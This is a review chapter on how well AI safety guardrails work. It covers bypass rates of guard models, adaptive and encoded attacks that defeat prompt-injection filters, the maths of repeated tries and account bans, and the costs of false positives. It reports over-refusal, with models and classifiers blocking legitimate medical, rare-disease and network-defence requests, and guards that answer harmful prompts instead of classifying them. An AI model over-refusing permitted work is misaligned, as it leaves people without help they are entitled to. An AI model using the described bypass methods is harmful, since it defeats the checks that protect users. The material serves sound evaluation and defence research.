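Testing guards on labelled text prevents the model's own refusals from complicating the results. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models this way. The team gave 1,993 English and Chinese prompts to four models that write a reasoning trace before the final response. Two of the four had been edited to stop refusing. The team kept 5,000 sets of prompt, trace and response, and three language models labelled each part as safe or unsafe by majority vote. In the tests on traces and responses, the guards also saw the prompt, so they worked as exchange classifiers.

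The main measure is again the F1 score. Its two parts are precision, the share of flagged items that really are unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe items that the guard flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The bypass rate is the share of unsafe content that a guard misses, or 1 minus its recall. The best guard on final responses, Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard-8B, missed 10.6% of the unsafe responses (a recall of 89.40%) and wrongly flagged 14.8% of the safe ones. Its precision was 83.05% and its F1 was 86.1. On reasoning traces, it missed 13.7% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the safe ones. The best guard on prompts, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.6% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of the safe ones.

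The 18 guards averaged an F1 of 75.8 on prompts, 66.3 on reasoning traces and 70.5 on final responses. Wu and colleagues conclude that traces are the hardest to judge. This matters to operators who show users the reasoning, because a trace can contain the harmful details even when the final response is a refusal.

These averages are less impressive than they look. A guard that flagged everything would have a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the share of unsafe items. In this test 45% of the final responses were unsafe, so such a guard would score

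$$\frac{2 \times 0.45 \times 1}{0.45 + 1} = 0.62,$$

or 62 out of 100. Four of the 18 guards scored lower than that, and the average guard scored only about 8 points higher. Unsafe items were more common among the prompts, where flagging everything would score 70 or slightly more. Some of the guards' apparent advantage on prompts therefore comes from the mix of items in the test.

The guards' F1 scores fell most when requests were in an encoded form that hides their meaning from a casual reader. On final responses, YuFeng-XGuard-8B's F1 fell from 86.1 to 35.2 and PolyGuard-8B's fell from 84.2 to 29.9. On traces, PolyGuard-8B's F1 fell from 82.6 to 15.3, and two smaller guards scored zero.

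Part of this drop may reflect a lower share of unsafe responses rather than worse judgement by the guards. Both sizes of Google's ShieldGemma have exactly the same scores on the encoded items, as they would if both had flagged everything. If they did, their score of 40.1 on final responses means that only about a quarter of those responses were unsafe, and a guard that flags everything would fall from 62 to 40 without getting any worse. However, YuFeng-XGuard-8B fell from far above the score of such a guard to below it, so its judgement did get worse. The low share of unsafe responses would also suggest that the encoding often prevented the models from giving a harmful answer.

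### Tests by companies with something to sell

In March 2026, Suisa and Oxenberg reported in *When Model Guardrails Break* that AprielGuard, an open guard model from ServiceNow, missed 42.2% of about 1,500 adversarial prompts. An automated tool created the prompts by disguising each of a set of basic malicious prompts in many ways. AprielGuard caught between 82% and 100% of the prompts in the five disguises it handled best, and its misses were concentrated in other disguises. Suisa and Oxenberg work for Lasso Security, which sells AI security products, and their article ends with an invitation to book a demonstration.

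AprielGuard read only the requests and had no language model behind it, so the 42.2% is a rate of missed detections. Suisa and Oxenberg write that 232 jailbreaks allowed the generation of restricted responses, but their test included no model that could have generated one. They also count 1,014 breaches of custom policy rules, although the guard missed only about 645 prompts, so some prompts must be counted more than once. They don't report how many harmless requests AprielGuard blocked. Their main finding is still plausible, because many of the successful prompts used techniques they class as the most basic.

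The lowest recent miss rate for a guard that reads answers also comes from an interested party. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that Reflection AI built to review logged conversations. It reads each response together with the request. On Reflection's test of 1,040 harmful and 3,298 safe responses, the team set every guard's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the safe ones. Iris missed 6.8% of the harmful responses, and the next best guard missed 34.3%. Iris missed none of the 75 harmful responses about fraud but 12 of the 97 about biological weapons, where a miss could matter far more. The test did not include an attacker who adapted to the guard. Many models already have F1 scores above 95 on several of the older public tests, so those tests no longer separate good guards from very good ones.

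### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Developers can also train guards on public test sets, or on very similar text, so a high score may show only that a guard recognises old attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts disguised a harmful request as ordinary professional work. The study tested the guards only on prompts, not on model outputs.

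| Guard model | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |

Accuracy here is the share of all prompts, harmful and harmless, that the guard classified correctly. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones, so the two columns aren't quite comparable. Young's totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but roughly a third of the harmful new ones, so the difference in harmless prompts doesn't explain its drop in accuracy.

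The drop doesn't prove that Qwen3Guard had seen the public prompts in training, because the new prompts may be harder or more ambiguous. Young wrote them himself, choosing styles that he expected to succeed. There are only 145 of them, so each figure in the last column is uncertain by about 8 percentage points. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's score fell the least, but mainly because it was already low on the public prompts.

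The same study found that two guards sometimes answered a harmful prompt instead of classifying it. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. In a well-built system, the user never sees the guard's own text. But software that treats an unreadable verdict as "safe" would let the request through, which is a good reason to block requests when the verdict can't be read.

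Developers can retrain a guard on new attacks, but this can cause many more false alarms. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a detector that checks web pages for text planted to mislead an AI agent. Before retraining, the attacks compromised one agent in 91.5% of runs. After retraining on those attacks, they never succeeded, but the detector's false alarms on legitimate notices rose from 1.1% to 38.9%. With a second agent, they rose to 76.7%. The detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general.

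### Attackers who adapt

A test with new prompts is still fixed if the prompts don't change when the guard blocks them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt to the defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Against one defence, which trains the model to ignore planted instructions, the success rate rose from 2% on a standard fixed test to 96% with the new attacks.

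Four of the 12 were separate filter models. In this test they looked for planted instructions in the material an AI agent reads, so they worked as input checks. An automated search used each filter's verdict and confidence score after every try to improve the next one. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the filters, including Google's commercial Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard.

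Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker more help than most real attackers get. Their attacker could see a score, while users of a live service normally learn only whether it blocked them. The team also assumed a large computing budget, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. More than 500 people in an online competition collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The researchers still recommend filters as one part of a defence, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

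*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found the same pattern in a smaller experiment. The defences that did best on fixed tests, including PIGuard, let through up to 50.0% of adaptive attacks on agents built with a 4-billion-parameter model. A weaker attacker, a different model or both may explain why this figure is lower than the one from the larger experiment.

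It is less clear how far these results apply to output guardrails. An attacker writes the input but can only influence the output, which must still be useful to the attacker after it passes the check. This should make output guardrails harder to bypass, but the evidence so far suggests that it doesn't make them hard enough to bypass. X-Teaming got past three guards that check the answer, and an automated attack beat Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier on nearly every biology prompt tried.

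Fixed attacks can still show which complete systems are weak. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tested commercial models in July 2026 through their public interfaces, with whatever safeguards the companies had in place. They assembled 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as biology or cyberattacks. Of the random combinations, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 chosen by the tester, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. Finding a universal combination by random search cost an estimated $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

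None of the 1,500 combinations was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The study left out attacks that adapt to the target, so this result puts both systems above a minimum standard but doesn't show how well they would resist a determined attacker. It also can't show how much of the protection came from output guardrails rather than input checks or safety training.

### Why published rates differ so widely

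*ExpGuard* (2026) reports that the original Llama Guard misses 41.4% of the harmful responses in one public collection and 69.6% in another, which again shows how much the test set matters. Some of these misses occur because the guard and the test set follow different rules. When Ovalle and colleagues checked six public collections of responses against Reflection's policy, two language models agreed that 16.2% of the labels conflicted with it. A guard that applied the policy perfectly would be marked wrong on those items.

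The threshold for flagging a response can matter just as much. On Reflection's test, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, acting as judge, missed 69% of harmful responses when it could flag at most 5% of safe ones, and 21% when the limit was 10%. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, so a small change in the false-alarm limit greatly changes the share of harmful responses it catches.

Studies of complete attacks also need a way to decide which answers are harmful, and they usually use another language model. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 papers and found that researchers often reuse a criterion from earlier work without stating it. When the study ran eight evaluators on identical answers, the attack success rate depended on the evaluator, as did which of two models looked more robust in one comparison. The most lenient method counts an attack as successful if the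 answer contains no refusal phrase. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), that method gave a 100% success rate for repeating unchanged requests. The rate was 50% when a language model assessed the content of the answers and 42% in an informal check by people.

Judges can also be wrong often enough to swamp the quantity they measure. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, reports that its panel of automated judges passed 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as hazardous. If those error rates applied equally to every system, and $u$ were the true share of hazardous responses, the measured share would be

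$$0.836\,u + 0.379\,(1-u).$$

The benchmark overstates how often systems give hazardous responses. It would report a rate of 37.9% for a system that never gave one, and 42.5% for a system that gave them in 10% of cases. The benchmark therefore comes with a warning not to take its absolute rates literally, and it grades systems against a common reference. FAR.AI's judge probably undercounts successful jailbreaks. Compared with human labels, it missed 23.6% of successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes.

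Some missed detections do no harm. Prompt Guard let through all 315 Bengali questions, but only 4.4% of them led to a harmful answer, the same share as with no guardrail. A model without safety training would probably have given many more harmful answers to the same questions.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that, for reasons like these, many published comparisons of attack success rates are not like for like. The objection applies to most rankings assembled from separate papers. A comparison within one study, such as Wang and colleagues' table, is safer because the prompts and the judge stay the same.

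### What happens over many tries

An attacker whose first try fails can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, the chance that all $k$ of them fail is $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each try has a 1% chance of bypassing the guardrail and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one bypass in 100 tries is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$, or about 63%. The table shows how quickly this chance grows even when the rate per try is low.

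| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Here $p$ is the attack success rate of the whole system, not the guardrail's bypass rate.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on how many answers they need. Suppose a project requires answers to ten separate questions, the number used in Anthropic's first tests, and each try has a 1% chance of succeeding. With 100 tries at each question, the chance of getting all ten answers is $0.634^{10}$, or about 1%. With 500 tries at each, it is about 94%. Needing many answers therefore protects well against casual attackers, but offers little protection if a patient attacker uses a script to keep trying.

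*The Great Pretender* (2026) measures how reliable a jailbreak is by counting a request as a success only if all $k$ tries work. If each try works with probability $p$, the chance of this is $p^k$, so a jailbreak that works 90% of the time succeeds ten times in a row only 35% of the time. This chance falls as $k$ grows, while the chance of at least one success rises. A paper's "success rate over ten tries" can refer to either measure.

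In practice, repeated attempts to bypass a guardrail are rarely independent. A classifier with fixed settings returns the same result for the same text, so resending an identical request to an input guardrail works no better than sending it once. Output guardrails are more vulnerable to this repetition because the model usually words its answer differently, so each attempt gives the guardrail a new text to check.

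Requests also differ in difficulty, and this makes the simple formula too pessimistic. Suppose that 1% of harmful requests always get through and the other 99% never do. The average chance per try is 1%, but after 100 tries at each request the attacker has still succeeded with only 1% of them. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) handles the cases in between by treating the chance per try as unknown and describing its spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If that curve has parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the expected share of requests that succeed within $k$ tries is

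$$1-\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{\beta+i}{\alpha+\beta+i}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 9.9$, for example, the average chance per try is again 1%, but most requests almost never succeed and a few succeed much more often. After 100 tries the expected share is about 22%, well below 63%. An operator can't tell which figure is closer from a test that tries each request once.

An attacker who learns from each refusal and changes the wording may start with a chance of success close to zero and end with one close to 100%, as in the experiments by Nasr and colleagues. The average success rate of early attempts is then a poor predictor of how often later ones succeed.

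Account bans limit the number of tries. Suppose that the operator bans the account with probability $d$ after each failed try, and that the attacker otherwise keeps going. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}.$$

When each try has a 1% chance of bypassing the guardrail, an attacker's chance of succeeding before being banned is about 50% if one failure in a hundred leads to a ban, and about 9% if one in ten does. Banning users after every failure would reduce it to 1%, but would also ban many innocent users whose requests the guardrail had wrongly flagged. Bans are much less effective if attackers can open new accounts. With one ban in ten failures, an attacker who can open ten accounts has about a 62% chance of success, assuming the operator doesn't connect them. Rate limits mainly delay the attacker. At ten tries a day, 100 tries take ten days and still give a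 63% chance of success, unless the operator notices the pattern and intervenes.

Output guardrails don't help much once a working technique for bypassing them is public, because the next person may need only one try. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates this situation. In the simulation, people begin harmful projects at random times, and their chance of success grows with the time they spend. When someone releases a universal jailbreak, every unfinished project keeps its progress and continues as if the safeguards were gone.

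## Wrongly blocked requests, delay and computing cost

An operator who wants fewer attacks to get through can lower the guardrail's threshold, but the guardrail then blocks more harmless requests. Every check also takes time and computing power. These drawbacks affect safety as well as convenience, because they limit how strict a guardrail an operator is willing to run.

### The trade-off as a curve

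In practice, some harmless texts score higher than some harmful ones, so an operator can't set a threshold that avoids all mistakes. A nurse's question about a lethal dose may score higher than a well-disguised request for a poison. Any threshold that blocks the disguised request would then also block the nurse's question.

To see the effect of the overlap, suppose the scores of harmless texts form a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The scores of harmful texts form a bell curve of the same width, centred on 2 for a weaker classifier and on 3 for a better one.

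| Threshold | Harmless texts blocked (both classifiers) | Harmful texts caught, weaker classifier | Harmful texts caught, better classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.1% | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 69.1% | 93.3% |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 97.7% |

An ROC curve plots the share of harmful texts a classifier catches against its false positive rate, the share of harmless texts it wrongly blocks. Each classifier's curve climbs steeply and then flattens. Lowering the weaker classifier's threshold from 3.0 to 2.5 catches another 15% of harmful texts and blocks another 0.5% of harmless ones. Lowering it from 1.5 to 1.0 also catches another 15%, but blocks another 9.2% of harmless texts.

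Changing the threshold only moves the guardrail to another point on the same curve. To both catch more harmful texts and block fewer harmless ones, the operator needs a classifier with a higher curve. When each classifier in the table is set to catch 84.1% of harmful texts, the weaker one blocks 15.9% of harmless texts and the better one blocks 2.3%.

The best point on the curve depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let $r$ be the share of texts that are harmful, $D$ the share of harmful texts caught and $F$ the false positive rate. If a missed harmful text costs $C_{\text{miss}}$ and a wrongly blocked harmless one costs $C_{\text{block}}$, the average cost per text is

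$$C_{\text{miss}}\,r\,(1-D) + C_{\text{block}}\,(1-r)\,F.$$

This cost is lowest where the slope of the curve is

$$\frac{dD}{dF} = \frac{C_{\text{block}}\,(1-r)}{C_{\text{miss}}\,r}.$$

Suppose one text in a million is harmful. If the operator considers a miss a million times as bad as a wrong block, the slope should be about 1. For the better classifier, this means a threshold of 1.5, at which it blocks 6.7% of harmless texts. If a miss is only 10,000 times as bad, the slope should be about 100. The best threshold is then about 3.0, at which the classifier blocks 0.1% of harmless texts but misses half of the harmful ones.

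Developers weigh false positives and false negatives differently. At Google, Kramár and colleagues gave false positives the heaviest weight when they set the thresholds for their probes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the opposite preference, with classifiers designed to block a wide safety margin of requests that are probably harmless.

More training doesn't reliably make a guard better at both catching harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), developers added training data to a guard model in six rounds and changed the training objective once. The model repeatedly got better at either catching disguised harmful requests or allowing harmless ones in similar disguises, while getting worse at the other. Across all tests, it wrongly blocked 26.8% of harmless items and missed 15.6% of harmful ones. Of the 35 guards in the comparison, eight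 missed fewer harmful items and 25 wrongly blocked fewer harmless ones.

A threshold that works well on one kind of text can also work badly on another. The same guard wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless responses in one test set and 56.3% in another. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found that probes with thresholds carried over from other data blocked most of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones in topic. Other classifiers in the study blocked fewer harmless requests but missed many harmful ones.

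Another weakness of probes is that they use the guarded model's activations, which can change whenever the developer updates the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines thresholds that stay fixed through such an update. It counts a guardrail as damaged if its false positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. Operators therefore have to measure the false positive rate again after each update.

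### One correct block in 527

When harmful messages are rare, most of the messages that even a very accurate guardrail blocks are harmless. For example, a service might handle a billion messages a day, of which one in a million is harmful. If its guardrail catches 95% of the harmful messages and has a false positive rate of 0.05%, it will block 950 harmful messages and about 500,000 harmless ones each day. That false positive rate is about the share of real traffic that Anthropic's least compute-intensive classifier system refused.

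| | Harmful messages | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Blocked | 950 | about 500,000 |
| Delivered | 50 | about 999,499,000 |

Only 950 of roughly 500,950 blocks are correct, or one in 527. In general, the share of blocks that are correct is

$$\frac{rD}{rD + (1-r)F}.$$

With the same guardrail, about two-thirds of blocks would be correct if one message in 1,000 were harmful. If only one in a million were harmful, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million for half of the blocks to be correct, more than 500 times lower than in the example.

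Most users would hardly notice this guardrail. Someone who sends 20 messages a day would be wrongly blocked about once every 100 days. Wrong blocks would be a bigger problem for an AI agent that works through long tasks. If the guardrail checks 500 steps in a task and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block is $1 - 0.9995^{500}$, or about 22%.

Human review of every block would be very expensive. At two minutes per block, reviewing a single day's blocks would take about 16,700 hours, a full day's work for some 2,100 people. Even if reviewers judged 99% of harmless messages and 99% of harmful ones correctly, they would uphold about 940 correct blocks and 5,000 wrong ones, so five out of six upheld blocks would still be wrong.

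An operator could review only the blocks that users appeal against. Suppose 2% of wrongly blocked users appeal, and 20% of correctly blocked users, who may have more reason to persist. Reviewers would get about 10,000 appeals over harmless messages and 190 over harmful ones. A reviewer who granted every appeal without reading it would be right 98% of the time, but would release all 190 harmful messages. The operator therefore has to measure reviewers' accuracy on harmful cases separately, for instance by adding known harmful examples to the queue.

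At these rates, a ban after every block would affect about 526 innocent users for each guilty one. Waiting for several blocks before banning someone helps only if false alarms affect different people each time, but a toxicologist may set off the guardrail every day with legitimate requests.

### Three cloud platforms

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared the built-in filters of three large cloud platforms in tests finished before 10 March 2025. Its report, *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market*, does not name the platforms. The researchers used the same language model on each platform and set every safety filter to its strictest level. They sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts that had worked in earlier research.

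| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts the input filter blocked (of 123) | 65 (53%) | 112 (91%) | 114 (92%) |
| Harmless prompts the input filter blocked (of 1,000) | 1 (0.1%) | 6 (0.6%) | 131 (13.1%) |
| Harmful answers the output filter blocked (of 14) | 9 (64%) | 13 (93%) | 8 (57%) |
| Harmless prompts whose answers the output filter blocked (of 1,000) | 0 | 2 (0.2%) | 0 |

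Platform 3's input filter stopped two more jailbreak prompts than Platform 2's but also blocked 125 more harmless ones, most of them mathematics questions. Platform 2's filter therefore seems better at telling jailbreak prompts from harmless ones, and Platform 3's customers would probably benefit from a more lenient setting. Platform 1's filter blocked almost no harmless prompts but let through nearly half of the jailbreak prompts, possibly because of a different setting, a weaker classifier or both.

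For the output test, the researchers switched off the input filters. The model itself refused 109 of the 123 jailbreak prompts, which left 14 harmful answers for the output filters to catch. The three platforms' filters missed five (36%), one (7%) and six (43%) of them. This is a rare direct measurement of how commercial output filters perform when the model has not refused, but with only 14 answers, the differences between the platforms could be due to chance.

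Unit 42 attributes the output filters' low false positive rate to the model, which nearly always gives a harmless answer to a harmless prompt. The choice of prompts probably also helped keep the rate low. They came from collections of photography descriptions, short encyclopedia-style questions, mathematics problems and Python code, plus some added prompts that used alarming words innocently. They hardly covered fields like medicine, where a harmless answer can closely resemble a harmful one.

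Palo Alto Networks sells products that protect AI systems and promotes them in the report, so it benefits if readers find the platforms' own filters inadequate. Some of the report's figures also disagree slightly. It lists Platform 1 as blocking 65 of the 123 jailbreak prompts, which would mean it missed 58, but elsewhere gives the number missed as 51.

### Judging the response instead of the request

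Input guardrails block many requests that the model would have answered safely. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) tried to reduce this over-refusal with OutGuard, a guardrail for models that accept both text and images. It uses the model's hidden states, activations like those that probes use, to predict whether the response will be harmful. In training, only responses that gave harmful help counted as unsafe, while refusals and cautionary replies to harmful requests counted as safe.

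OutGuard works in three steps:

1. At each layer of the model, a small classifier gives every token a weight, so that a few harmful phrases can outweigh a lot of neutral text.
2. The classifier combines the weighted hidden states and predicts whether the response is harmful.
3. The layers whose classifiers did well on validation data take a majority vote.

On its main test with the model LLaVA 1.6, OutGuard missed 5.5% of harmful responses and wrongly blocked 7.5% of safe ones. An earlier detector, LoD, missed 0.3% and wrongly blocked 62.5%. When Li and Zhan retrained LoD on OutGuard's data and labels, it missed 9.5% and wrongly blocked 11.2%. Much of the reduction in wrongly blocked responses therefore seems to come from the new training data and labels rather than from OutGuard's more elaborate design.

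The comparison also favours guardrails that judge the response. If an input guardrail blocks a harmful request that the model would have refused anyway, the test counts this as a wrong block, even though the user loses nothing of value. XSTest is a fairer measure. It includes harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as how to "kill" a computer process. OutGuard did better than the other guardrails on these prompts, but the refusal rate was still 58% with LLaVA and 63% with Qwen 3.5. On unfamiliar test data, OutGuard wrongly blocked 21% and 26% of safe responses.

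OutGuard took about 0.2 seconds per decision and used an extra 1.37 GB of memory, about a tenth of what LLaVA needs. Li and Zhan say OutGuard decides before the model produces its output, but their formulas use hidden states from every token of the response, so it isn't clear how much of the response the model has to generate before OutGuard can decide.

### When the output is a plan of action

Checking the output can also cause more false alarms than checking the request. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compared six guardrails for AI systems that control robots. The researchers gave agents 300 safe and 300 unsafe household tasks in a simulator, and disguised the unsafe ones with five kinds of jailbreak. Some guardrails checked the instruction before the model made a plan (the perception stage). Others checked the finished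 plan, which is the model's output, or each action just before the robot carried it out.

Llama Guard 3 Vision, a version of Llama Guard that can also read images, wrongly stopped far more safe tasks at the planning stage than at the perception stage. With GPT-4o as the planner and text as the only input, its false alarm rate was 2.7% at the perception stage and 21.7% at the planning stage. It also missed slightly more attacks at the planning stage, 44.4% compared with 40.0%. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, its false alarm rate rose from 2.7% to 18.4%, and that of another guard model, EMBGuard, rose from 18.1% to 26.8%. The researchers suggest that the verbs in a detailed plan look more dangerous out of context. For example, a guard might flag "Pick up the knife" if it doesn't have the user's request for a sliced tomato.

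The table gives the results for GPT-4o at the planning stage and for two guardrails that check individual actions.

| Guardrail | Safe tasks wrongly stopped | Safe tasks completed | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.8% | – |
| Llama Guard, plan only | 21.7% | 53.0% | 44.4% |
| Llama Guard, plan and image | 11.7% | 57.9% | 66.1% |
| EMBGuard, plan only | 31.1% | 45.8% | 38.0% |
| EMBGuard, plan and image | 19.4% | 50.5% | 66.2% |
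| AgentSpec, each action | 3.4% | 63.8% | 80.5% |
| RoboSafe, each action | 91.0% | 11.3% | 7.2% |

When given a camera image, the guard models stopped fewer tasks, both safe and unsafe, much as they would with a higher threshold. RoboSafe missed the fewest attacks, mainly because it stopped almost everything. A guardrail that ignored the task and stopped 91% of tasks at random would miss 9% of attacks, hardly more than RoboSafe did. With DeepSeek-V3.2, RoboSafe distinguished somewhat between safe tasks and attacks, wrongly stopping 74.9% of safe tasks and missing 22.5% of attacks.

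### Delay and computing cost

RoboSafe was also the slowest of the six, because it uses a language model to assess every small action. Safe tasks took 4.45 times as long as with no guardrail when GPT-4o made the plans, and 20.4 times as long when DeepSeek-V3.2 did. RoboGuard, which makes the planner try again after a rejected plan, slowed the two agents by factors of 2.8 and 15, respectively. These ratios probably understate the delay for tasks the guardrail allows, because tasks it stops end early.

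Simpler checks took far less time than RoboSafe. In the GPT-4o runs, RoboSafe took 22.8 seconds on each safe task, while the guard models took between 0.12 and 0.60 seconds. AgentSpec, which compares each action with fixed rules, took practically no time but missed four out of five attacks.

For a text service, the cost of computing may matter as much as the delay. Kramár and colleagues point out that a language-model judge about as capable as the guarded model could double the cost of running the service. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model judge. They also tested a cascade that allows requests scoring below a lower threshold, blocks those above an upper one, and sends only those in between to a language model. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error score than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, the uncertainty was wide, and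 the study covered only requests.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning, in which a language model works through a written policy, took up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches. At that level, it adds about 19% to the computing used for everything else, compared with roughly 1% for Anthropic's probe-and-classifier system. OpenAI limits the extra computing with a cascade that starts with small, fast classifiers.

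### Who gets blocked

A guardrail with a false positive rate of 0.05% wrongly blocks one message in 2,000. These errors could be spread evenly across users or concentrated on one topic. If one message in 1,000 is about inherited diseases, and the guardrail wrongly blocks half of those and nothing else, the rate is still 0.05%, but the service is almost useless to a genetics clinic.

In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found this kind of clustering when they gave the model eight sets of medical questions through Anthropic's developer interface. Claude Fable 5 refused 17.4% of a set of medical licensing questions, 20.0% of questions about published research and 99.4% of 1,122 rare-disease cases. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% in any of these sets. Every rare-disease refusal came back as an empty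 reply with a refusal code, which suggests that a classifier blocked the request before the model answered.

The refusals varied with the subject of the question rather than its difficulty. In the licensing set, 92.3% of the questions Fable refused were in preclinical science, compared with 45.1% of those it answered. When the researchers repeated the refused rare-disease cases with plainer wording, Fable still refused 99.7% of one group, largely severe metabolic diseases in children. It refused 48.8% of another group, in which the cases it answered were mostly adult autoimmune diseases. (The paper assigns these two rates to the original wording, but its totals match the repeat.) The paper dates from July 2026, before Anthropic relaxed its biology classifier.

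Security workers have a similar problem, because defending a network involves the same tools and vocabulary as attacking one. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from students defending live computer systems in a competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall, counting vague or evasive help as refusal. They refused 43.8% of requests about making a system more secure and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. These refusals came from the models' own safety training, so the rates don't transfer directly to external guardrails. But a classifier trained on similar examples could easily make the same mistakes.

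Explaining the purpose of a request did not help the students. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed those statements from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Attackers often claim to have permission, so the models may have learned to treat such claims as a sign of an attack. A guardrail that checks only the answer does not receive the explanation, so it can't take the user's job into account unless the operator supplies that information separately.

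### When operators loosen a guardrail

Operators loosen guardrails that get in the way, although clear public cases of one switching a guardrail off are hard to find. OpenAI often launches a model with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. Anthropic rewrote its biology rules after complaints about wrong blocks, and cut fallbacks by about 85%. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some of those blocks stopped sessions in the middle of a task. Anthropic says the retrained classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but its announcement doesn't compare miss rates before and after the change. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the drop in fallbacks came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more risk.

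To avoid delay, OpenAI sometimes runs its safety reasoning alongside the service instead of making the user wait for a verdict, and steps in afterwards if it finds something unsafe. Azure's and Bedrock's asynchronous modes involve the same compromise. The classifier's measured accuracy stays the same, but it gives less protection because users can see unsafe output before the check finishes.

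## What happened when a guardrail failed after release: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic tightened Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier under pressure from the US government, five weeks before it loosened the model's biology classifier. It had released the model on June 9, 2026, and withdrew it from every customer on June 12, after the government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's safeguards. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with the stricter classifier. The episode is well documented, but mostly by Anthropic, which had a lot to lose if the bypass looked serious.

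### The safeguards at launch

Until June, Anthropic had given models this strong only to selected organisations, because the models are so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* puts the number of organisations at about 200. Fable 5 differed from Mythos 5, which remained restricted, only in its safeguards.

The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). They worked in two stages, much like Anthropic's earlier probe-and-classifier system. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

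Anthropic also gave Fable 5 a larger safety margin than any model before it. After the model returned, Anthropic published a post that sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
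| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
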